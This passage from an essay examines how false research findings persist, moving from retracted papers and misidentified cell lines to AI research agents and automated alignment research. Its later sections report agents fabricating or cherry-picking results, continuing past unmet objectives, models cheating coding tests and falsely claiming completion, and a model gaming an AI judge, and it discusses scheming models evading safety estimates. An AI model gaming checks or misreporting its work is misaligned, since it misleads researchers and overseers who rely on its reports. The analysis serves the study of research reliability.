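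A 2024 review, *Influence of Adipokines on Metabolic Dysfunction and Aging*, credits the *Science* paper with first demonstrating that visfatin binds to the insulin receptor. Teixeira da Silva, Dobránszki and Bornemann-Cimenti (2016) report in *Citing retracted papers has a negative domino effect on science* that the binding result was the part the university had found faulty. A 2025 review, *Unraveling the Mystery of Insulin Resistance*, also described the binding as a finding of recent research.

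Four reviews are too few to show how common each use is among 1,351 citations, but they do show that noting a retraction is not enough if the author then repeats the claim.

Teixeira da Silva and colleagues suggest that people also kept citing the paper because the journal's website marked the retraction poorly and unmarked copies were still in circulation.

### Do errors spread through indirect citation?

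A claim could also spread to authors who never read the original paper. Van der Vet and Nijveen found no sign of this in the citation network of the retracted *Nature* paper on cell death. They think this is because the paper was easy to find, so anyone writing about the subject cited it directly. They suspect that a claim from a less visible journal spreads more slowly but loses its link to the source more easily. In their case, direct citation was a bigger problem. About 20 new papers cited the *Nature* paper directly in the year after the retraction, and only two showed any awareness that the result was in dispute.

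*Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that retracted papers do more harm to papers that cite them indirectly, because it measures harm in lost citations rather than errors. A paper is harmed if it receives fewer citations than expected for its journal and field. In the fourth year after publication, the median shortfall was 19% for papers that cited a retracted paper directly and 47% for papers six steps away. An effect of retraction should weaken with distance, so the growing shortfall probably reflects some other difference between the papers.

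Medicine gives clearer examples of indirect spread, because doctors rarely work from single trials. Committees often base treatment guidelines on meta-analyses, so a guideline can depend on a false trial it never cites.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials. Reviewers had included 312 of these in meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues could exactly reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses, so they removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results:

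| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Size of effect changed by more than 50% | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both the direction and the significance of their result. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most fragile, and in 5% of the affected meta-analyses every trial had been retracted. Removing sound trials would probably have caused some of the changes in significance too, because removing any trial leaves less data. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how much retracted papers matter. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the retracted data made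 no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half.

Xu and colleagues also found 157 guidelines and similar documents that cited reviews with badly affected results. The number that relied on those results could be lower, because a review can contain many results and a guideline may use only the sound ones. One review of drugs for nausea after surgery compared droperidol with granisetron in 19 trials, 16 of which were later retracted. Patients on droperidol had seemed 36% more likely to feel sick, but the three remaining trials showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that comparison.

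Nobody knows how many patients received worse treatment because of false trials. To find out, researchers would have to show that a false trial changed a recommendation, that doctors followed the recommendation, and that patients did worse than they otherwise would have.

### Cell lines under the wrong name

Biologists have known for more than half a century that many of their cell lines are misidentified. A cell line is a stock of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The first human cell line, HeLa, came from a 1951 sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumor. HeLa cells grow so well that a few stray ones can take over another culture.

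In 1967 Stanley Gartler reported that 18 supposedly different cell lines had become HeLa, and Walter Nelson-Rees later raised the number to more than 40. Colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, a 2026 review.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines with no known genuine stock. They found 32,755, or a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Up to 10% of these may be false matches, but the search also missed many papers that name their cell lines only in the main text. More than half of the papers date from 2000 or later, and about half a million other papers cite them.

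Many of the conclusions may still be right. If a biologist only needed a human cell of some kind, it may not matter which one it was. But a claim about a particular disease can lose its support entirely. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* tested six widely used lines of adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer that usually starts in the salivary glands. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, and the other two came from a mouse and a rat.

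Horbach and Halffman picked three cases at random and read what scientists published after the mistake was known:

| Cell line | Supposed identity | Real identity | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | PC-3, an older prostate cancer line | 20 of 22 used it; 2 mentioned the mistake |
| Four thymic lines | Thymus cells | Liver cancer | 13 of the latest 15 used them as thymus cells |
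| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 14 of 18 used it without comment; 3 showed awareness |

In one study, researchers repeated an ALVA-31 experiment in PC-3 to check that the result was not specific to one type of cell. ALVA-31 and PC-3 were the same cells, so the second experiment was not the independent confirmation they thought it was.

Researchers have continued to use misidentified cell lines. *Cell line authentication* reports that at least 5.2% of 4,138 human cell lines checked in manuscripts submitted to a journal over three years were misidentified. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that scientists studying cancer of the upper throat used and cited lines contaminated with HeLa more after an official warning than before it.

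### Why is so little undone?

Scientists have had a standard genetic test for cell lines since 2001, and a public register lists the false ones. But the register doesn't list the papers that used them, and nobody is responsible for checking those papers. Journals usually act only when someone complains about one of their own articles. Researchers know best which cells they used, but they gain little from drawing attention to an old mistake.

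Retraction is also too harsh for most of these papers. Horbach and Halffman found that some researchers had written more than a hundred of them, nearly always in good faith. They suggest attaching a short notice to each paper that correctly identifies the cells, and letting readers judge the consequences. This is sensible because data on bladder cancer cells are still useful once people know what the cells are.

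Authors often do nothing even when someone tells them about a problem. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers alerted authors to citations of retracted work in 88 articles. Half replied, and 11 made corrections. According to a figure quoted in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only about 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a trial they included was retracted. Xu and colleagues found that 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so those authors could have avoided the problem by checking.

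Journals rarely retract papers for citing retracted work. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, 218,561 biomedical papers cited at least one retracted paper, and journals retracted 683 of them (0.3%) over the next 33 months. Most of the others probably need no correction, since they mention the retracted work only in passing, but citation data can't show which ones need correcting.

The second obstacle is that someone has to read each paper. Meta-analyses are the easiest case, because reviewers list the trials they combined and usually give the numbers. Even so, Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers to extract the data and three specialists to redo the calculations.

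At an hour per paper, one person would need about 17 years to read the 32,755 papers on misidentified cells, which is much less work than the research itself took. Reading the half a million papers that cite them would take another 260 years, mostly spent on papers that turn out not to depend on the cells.

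## Does the same failure occur in research run by AI?

AI research agents often accept weak checks of their own work and then build on the results, but researchers have mostly observed this within single projects. There is no well-documented case yet of AI systems basing a whole line of research on one false finding. The closest large-scale example involves human researchers who study AI. In 2025 many of them used one family of language models to show that their training methods worked, much as biologists had relied on misidentified cell lines.

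### When random rewards seemed to work

These researchers were training models to reason with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a math problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A popular version of the method then scores each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

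Here r is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, the scores contain no information about math, so the model shouldn't improve.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models improve anyway. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with different kinds of reward. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test.

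| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. A gain on Qwen was therefore weak evidence that a new kind of reward worked. Yet Shao and colleagues listed ten recent papers that had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also repeated two recent methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but usually not on others.

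One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problem from a newly released test. On arithmetic problems that the team then generated, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made it worse.

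Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from random rewards with Llama models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train an OLMo model on strings of random text. The outcome depended heavily on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The researchers suggest random training can strengthen a useful habit the model already has.

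For Qwen, one such habit is writing code while working out an answer, even though it can't run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without.

The training method may favor existing habits because it limits how far a word's probability can rise in one step. With a limit of 20%, for example, a common word could rise from 50% to 60%, but a rare one only from 1% to 1.2%. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias. Chen and colleagues argue that the bias is too weak to improve a model directly.

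Some papers also started from scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with other measurements of the same models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the reported starting score was 49.4%, but other researchers had measured about 64% before training. Random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, a gain of 21 points from the lower figure but only about 7 from the higher one. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because a better test setup might also have raised the score after training. But it is reasonable to expect a training method to beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

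Qwen also seems unusually tolerant of wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a study in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with all rewards correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers these problems affect. At least ten relied heavily on Qwen, but that doesn't make their conclusions false. A paper's conclusions lose their support only if it has no results from other models or from a test that wasn't in Qwen's training data. The measurements still stand, as they do in many papers on misidentified cells.

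The correction was quick. In April 2025, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* warned that many recent claims might not survive careful re-evaluation, and the papers by Shao's and Wu's groups followed in June and July. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined several of the surprising claims, including one that a single training example can work as well as a full data set. Anyone could download the models and tests, so outsiders could check the claims within weeks, as they did with LK-99.

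### How reliable are research agents?

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes so that the agents' language models could not have seen the answers.

| Possible fault | What they found |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | The agents chose tests on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list |
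| Training on the test data | Neither did, but both sometimes made up or trimmed data sets without reporting it |
| Misusing measures of success | No sign of deliberate misuse, but some arbitrary choices |
| Reporting only the best results | Both favored experiments that did well on the test data, even when their other results were weak |

To check whether the agents trained on the test data, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the examples. A method that wasn't trained on the test data could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would have been a sign of cheating.

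The last fault is selective analysis, the same problem as in the 2018 Majorana paper. If an agent runs many experiments and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this is common in agents that use a single score both to guide their search and to certify the result. A reader of the finished paper can't see the discarded experiments. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot the four faults, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, little better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the agent's logs and code.

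*MLR-Bench* (2025) covers 201 machine learning research tasks, six language models and a coding agent, with all the systems dating from May 2025 or earlier. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the researchers inspected.

Papers written by AI still had serious faults in 2026. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked 75 papers written by five AI systems. For the worst system on each measure, they could verify the reported scores in only 42% of papers, 21% of the references did not exist, and the code matched the described method in only 20% of papers. Their own system, which links each claim to its evidence, invented no references and passed every check of its scores, but the same team at Google designed both the system and the audit.

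*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) provides the best evidence that one mistake can affect later steps. In 58 of 64 submissions, agents treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, they noticed a shortfall but only recorded it or carried on. In one example, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives and went on to write the paper. *Into the Unknown* also describes an agent that kept relying on its own checking program in later reviews without making sure that the program covered the original plan. Some required experiments were still missing at the end. The checker served as a foundational finding within that project, because every later review assumed that it worked.

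All these percentages are rough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that the evidence comes almost entirely from the verdicts of experts or a single AI judge, and that researchers have seldom tested how accurate those verdicts are. The studies also count different faults, so they can't show whether agents are improving. Many earlier tests used models that are now old, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several that nobody seems to have repeated on newer ones. The studies give no comparable rates for human researchers, who also leave out inconvenient experiments, as Begley and Ellis found.

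### Where agents succeed

Agents do much better when they can reliably test whether an idea works. Mathematics is the clearest case, because software can check a formal proof step by step, although a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Jeannot (2026) recounts in *The Industrialization of Research* that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture in May 2026.

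Some safety research can also provide such a test. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

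Without such a test, models seem to judge research poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A single model that guessed would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and with several models guessing, the chance that at least one would do so is higher, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

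### Could automated safety research mislead its users?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this weakness could be catastrophic. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. One plan is to have each generation of AI do much of the research on whether the next is safe. The final product would be an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The paper concludes that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. The argument has four main steps:

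1. Alignment research depends on judgments that people can't check reliably, such as whether good behavior in tests predicts good behavior elsewhere.
2. Training favors research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.
3. Agents share training data, training methods and often weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they tend to make the same mistakes.
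4. Scientists normally correct mistakes by trying things out, but developers can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it is misaligned.

The first step is true of only some alignment research. Anthropic's agents could measure whether a method reduced deception and sycophancy, but researchers had already characterized those failures well. They have no equally direct measure of a hidden goal in a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

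An objection to the second step is that every kind of review misses the errors that reviewers find hardest to see. Schön also adjusted his data to fit what his colleagues expected. The number of serious errors that remain matters most, so a review that leaves ten well-hidden errors may be better than one that leaves fifty obvious ones.

Some evidence suggests that training encourages agents to look successful. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch today.

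Experiments with automated checkers support the second step more strongly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model against an AI judge that certain stock openings could fool. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". The effect may be weaker with human reviewers, because they are less consistent than a fixed judge and see far fewer attempts than the thousands a model can make in training.

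The third step matters because ten studies that share an assumption may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of ten studies gets a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to about 59,000 to 1 (3¹⁰). If all ten depend entirely on the same doubtful assumption, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is unsafe.

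Developers could reply that they will use models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that this helps less than one might hope. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as those of n independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors.

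These results are good evidence that AI judges share errors, but the judges assessed short texts and answers, not research programs. The studies also don't show that human reviewers are more independent. To compare the two groups, someone would have to measure the same correlation among people judging the same items.

On the fourth step, developers do get some feedback, because they release weaker models and learn from the problems that follow. Bowkis and colleagues reply that these lessons may not carry over to models more capable than people. This worry is serious, but it applies just as much to alignment research done by humans. The case that AI-run research is worse therefore depends mainly on the second and third steps, along with related concerns such as agents making mistakes that few humans would. For example, an agent may give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model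 being tested.

The argument shows how a large body of AI-written safety research could look convincing and still be wrong, but not how likely that is. The likelihood depends on how many errors get past review and how strongly those errors are related.

### How does AI-run research compare with the human cases?

AI-run research has a fairly clear advantage on two of the conditions that let false findings last so long, and may have a slight one on a third. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has directly compared AI-run and human-run research.

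| Condition | Human cases | AI-run research | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of dependent work | Usually months or years | Hours or days | Humans |
| Independence of checkers | Varies | Often low | Humans, probably |
| Cost of rerunning | Often high | Low for computer experiments | AI |
| Completeness of records | Often poor | Can be nearly complete | AI, if developers share them |
| Motives to defend a result | Careers, reputations, money | The developer's interests; habits from training | AI, slightly |

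Jeannot describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. An agent this fast could run dozens of follow-up experiments in the week a person takes to check the first one. Speed can also help with correction, but only if someone suspects a mistake and looks for it.

Jeannot argues that human scientists' errors are largely uncorrelated, while agents built on the same model share the same blind spots at every stage. This overstates how independent human errors are. Polywater laboratories repeated the same contamination, and psychiatric geneticists habitually ran studies that were far too small. But human laboratories tend to have different equipment and training, and sometimes they are rivals.

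*AutoResearch AI* (2026) notes that computational research is easy to replay and relatively cheap to verify, unlike research in biology or medicine. Rerunning an experiment can expose invented numbers and lucky results, but not a bug in the code, such as the one that misled Chang. Agents have also had trouble replicating published research. No agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish on PRBench, a 2026 test described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

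Software can save every command, result and failed run, whereas Schön kept almost nothing. But outsiders often can't see these records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

An agent has no career to protect, and a developer can ask a fresh copy to review the work without telling it who did the original. But the 34 submissions in which agents left known shortfalls unfixed suggest that an agent can continue with a bad result without any such motive. The companies that run agents also have reasons to accept favorable results. One that wants to release a model has much the same incentive to believe a favorable safety result as Microsoft had to believe in the Majorana plateau.

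### Do false results enter later models through training?

Jeannot warns that a flawed result could enter the training data of the next generation of models. Those models would assume it when planning new experiments, and their papers would then help train the generation after that. If so, errors could last much longer than any one project. But the essay offers no data for this, and researchers have observed only parts of the process.

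Qwen could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, which is good evidence that models can memorize published text. It does not show that a model will treat a false scientific claim as true and base its research on it. Training data may also include the corrections. But authors rarely mention that a paper they cite has been retracted, so the training data might repeat a false claim many times for each correction.

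Researchers have also seen a faulty check change a model through training. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked. A developer would notice a drop that large. Bowkis and colleagues worry about subtler flaws in measures of safety that agents design and other agents then try to improve. Such a flaw could affect all later research that uses the measure, but so far this is a prediction.

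The idea that false findings spread through training is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test it by training two models on data that differ only in whether they include a particular false finding, then comparing the experiments each model proposes.

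## Which checks would have caught these results earlier?

No single check would have caught every false result in the earlier cases, because each catches only some kinds of error. The table applies five checks to the human cases. The matches are judgments made with hindsight, and they assume that someone would have acted on the check's findings.

| Check | Case it would probably have exposed | Case it would probably have missed | Main cost |
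|---|---|---|---|
| Release of raw data | Majorana plateau | Misidentified cell lines | Little to release the files, much more to read them |
| Independent direct replication before others build | Bone marrow cells that rebuild heart muscle | Polywater | Up to a year of a laboratory's time |
| Exchange of samples or devices | Schön's transistors | The heart's own stem cells | Scarce samples and a lost head start |
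| Analysis plan fixed in advance | The depression gene 5-HTTLPR | Schön's transistors | Slower start and less freedom to explore |
| Record of which results each study relies on | MsbA protein structures | STAP cells | A little work on every paper |

Releasing raw data works best against selective analysis. Two physicists exposed the problem with the Majorana plateau once they had some of the underlying data. Schön could not have released his data, which would have been a warning. But an experiment on a misidentified cell line produces complete and genuine files in which only the name of the cells is wrong.

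In 2004, other laboratories reported that they had failed to repeat the marrow result, but by then doctors had begun injecting marrow cells into patients. If the doctors had needed an independent replication in mice first, they would probably not have started. Replication is expensive, though, and in the polywater case it spread the error because laboratories repeated the contamination.

A request for a working transistor would have exposed Schön, who had none to send. Exchanging samples would have been less useful for checking the claim about the heart's own stem cells, because another laboratory would have received genuine c-kit cells, and the dispute was about what those cells turn into.

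The 2003 study of 5-HTTLPR had a significant result for symptoms of depression but not for the diagnosis. If a plan written in advance had named the diagnosis as the main outcome, the main result would have been negative. Such a plan would not stop someone like Schön, who could have invented data to fit it.

A record of what each study relies on shows people what to check, though it doesn't test anything itself. For the five structures from Geoffrey Chang's laboratory, it would have listed the same homemade program five times, so readers could have seen that the structures were not independent evidence. For OPERA, it would have listed a fiber delay that nobody had measured since 2007. It would not have helped with STAP cells, where the fault was in the original samples.

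### Registered reports and image screening

Registered reports provide the best evidence that a fixed plan changes what scientists publish. In this format, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. A journal that accepts the plan guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

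*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of the studies psychologists ran, because even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with a 90% chance of detecting an effect would have supported only 90% of them.

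Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for replications or for ideas they doubt. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a separate estimate that 60% of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles. These figures show that registered reports allow negative results to be published, but not how many of the positive results are true.

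Registered reports are still uncommon. According to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*, *PLOS One* has published 62 registered report articles since 2020, compared with 2,726 of its simpler study protocols. One reason may be that researchers see the format as time-consuming, as *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* notes.

Image screening is quicker because it needs only the published figures. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported that 3.8% of 20,621 biomedical papers contained problematic duplicated images, and that at least half of these had signs of deliberate manipulation. A journal that screened figures could have questioned the Aβ∗56 blots in 2006. But screening finds only copied or altered images, so it will miss a fabricator who makes a new image each time.

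There is little direct evidence about most other checks. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, found 105 studies of measures meant to make research more reliable. Only 15 measured whether results became easier to reproduce or replicate. Most of the others measured something that might help, such as whether authors shared their data. Only 5 of the 105 were randomized experiments.

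### Protzko's retracted study

The best-known test of replication before publication, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), was later retracted. Four groups of psychologists found 16 effects in pilot studies, confirmed them in large samples and then tried to replicate one another's findings. They reported that 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier projects. When one laboratory repeated another's discovery, the effect was 97% of its original size. The researchers credited large samples, open methods and preregistration, which means filing a plan before collecting the data.

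*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) recounts Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer's objection that the study could not show that these practices caused the high rate. The project had begun as a study of the decline effect, in which findings seem to weaken as scientists keep investigating them. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer added that it had not set out to measure replicability. The team had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although the paper said it had.

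*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cites, among other faults, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, points out in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that it sometimes counted the pilot studies, and sometimes the later confirmations, as the original discoveries, so it was unclear what the replication rate referred to.

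The retraction removes the paper's support for the claim that rigorous practices produce high replicability and makes the comparison with earlier projects unreliable. A later project replicated 55% of 274 published claims, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, but Protzko's 16 effects had already passed a pilot test, so they should have replicated at a higher rate anyway.

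The notice contains no accusation of invented data, and the replications are still evidence about those 16 effects. Nor does the retraction show that preregistration is useless, since comparing the filed plans with the paper helped critics find the problem. Reviewers had asked about the missing details of the pilots before publication, but the journal published the paper without them. A filed plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the results and the journal acts on any differences.

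### Gates and audits in research agents

Developers have built similar checks into research agents, and some closely follow the human versions. The agent in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) fixes its statistical test before it collects any data on a hypothesis. *YouRA* (2026) records failed hypotheses so that it can take them into account in later stages. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an agent tries to reproduce a paper's main result before other agents vary the analysis.

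Other systems use gates, which are programs that block a result until it meets set conditions. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested this on eight tasks. An agent with only instructions to criticize its own work claimed success on all eight, and Chen could verify none of the claims. A gate after each run cut the unsupported claims to two. Adding a second gate before each run took about 8.3% more time and left no unsupported claims, with seven tasks verified and one blocked.

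Chen designed the tasks and ran the evaluation alone. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the gates, because the first agent was free to skip the records that Chen later looked for. The gates mainly checked that a run had finished and its files existed, so a completed run with a wrong formula could pass.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, wrote gates that look inside the files. These compare each number in a report with the logs and search the code for warning signs, such as results that someone has typed in by hand. The team tested its own system on 16 finished projects, 7 of them defective:

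| Check | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gates | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| AI auditor (Codex) | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Both together | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

The gates blocked one of the five for the wrong reason. They missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the results. Another AI auditor, Claude Sonnet, missed the wrong sample size in all six attempts. The researchers had planted five of the seven defects. They also reclassified one project from defective to sound after an audit, and under the original label Codex would have caught seven of eight.

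Keeping better records also makes claims easier to check, though it may not make them more accurate. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system whose developers audited its claims and found 3.6% to 16.7% mismatched or unverifiable, a lower rate than for three other systems. Most of the difference came from fewer unverifiable claims. The claim checker that Meng and colleagues built at Google matched 627 of 639 numbers to a log, but it passed a paper that described a search guided by a language model, even though the code never called a language model.

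An audit can also check whether an agent has started from a false premise. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, let an agent choose an open problem and work on it without human help. It chose to look for a large set of 16-digit binary words that a reader can still tell apart after any two digits go missing. The agent found a recent paper with a set of 215 words and took that as the record. A second agent, assigned to audit the task, found a public set of 223 words on a leaderboard and confirmed it was valid. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known set and announced a new record. Instead it searched for 224 words, failed to find them, and reported a tie.

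Ganesan, an independent researcher, evaluated the system alone over three such runs. The audits took 11% to 19% of each run's spending on AI models. In one of the other runs, the agent had to find a sorting network (a fixed list of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order) with as few comparisons as possible. The agent set up the scoring backwards, so a network of 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455, and every check missed the error. If the search had found a network of 179, the system would have ranked it below the record and left it out of the report.

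Testing whether a measurement is stable can catch an error before the measurement becomes a baseline. In *AutoResearch* (2026), the company EvoMap reports that its system had to multiply two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds, with the time varying by less than 20% over ten trials. A first version was fast and accurate but failed the stability test. The system found that it had confused the processor time used by several threads with elapsed time. After correcting the error, it set a baseline of 3.4 milliseconds.

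EvoMap's own audit confirmed 4 problems in its system's work on this task and 5 to 8 in the work of each of four other systems. On an image search task, it confirmed 5 problems in its own system's work and 11 to 27 in the others'. The stability test caught the timing error because the error varied from run to run, but it would have missed a constant error like the one from OPERA's loose fiber.

### Sixteen agents and one bad database entry

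The most informative test of such checks was a randomized experiment, reported in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026). Kim, a chemical engineer at KAIST in South Korea, gave 16 copies of one AI agent a week to search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the best one for storing methane. Eight of the copies, chosen at random, had to pass a set of checks. All eight recalculated their final result from saved files, compared with one of the other eight.

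Of the 16 agents, 15 chose the same faulty entry, and the other never examined it. The real material has negatively charged ions between its layers, but whoever prepared the database had removed them along with the solvent, which left extra empty space for methane. The entry's calculated capacity was about 207 cubic centimeters of gas per cubic centimeter of material, compared with about 199 for the best material with a sound entry.

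Repeating the calculation could not have caught the error, because it was in the input. At least ten agents noted something odd about the material, but treated it as a reason for the high capacity. One worked out that the structure had a charge of +8, then assumed that negative groups missing from the file would balance it. Within the same week, three agents used the entry as a starting point or benchmark for new designs. Polywater was a larger case of the same problem, with contamination as the shared source of error instead of a database.

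### When is an early check worth its cost?

Checking everything would slow research badly, and false alarms add to the cost, as the two sound projects that VeriLoop's gates blocked show. As a rough guide, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the finding is false, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the cost of the later work it would save, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose a replication costs $100,000 and would expose a false finding 70% of the time. If 12 laboratories are each about to spend $100,000 building on the finding, the replication pays for itself when the chance that the finding is false is above 12%. If only two laboratories are, that chance has to be above 71%.

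The cases suggest that the decision to check a finding should depend mostly on how many people and projects rely on it and how much effort the easiest useful check would take. Measuring OPERA's fiber again or running Chang's data through another program would have taken little effort compared with what followed. Asking Schön to demonstrate a device would have been much easier than replicating his experiments. The heart cell claims justified even a major replication effort because patients were relying on them.

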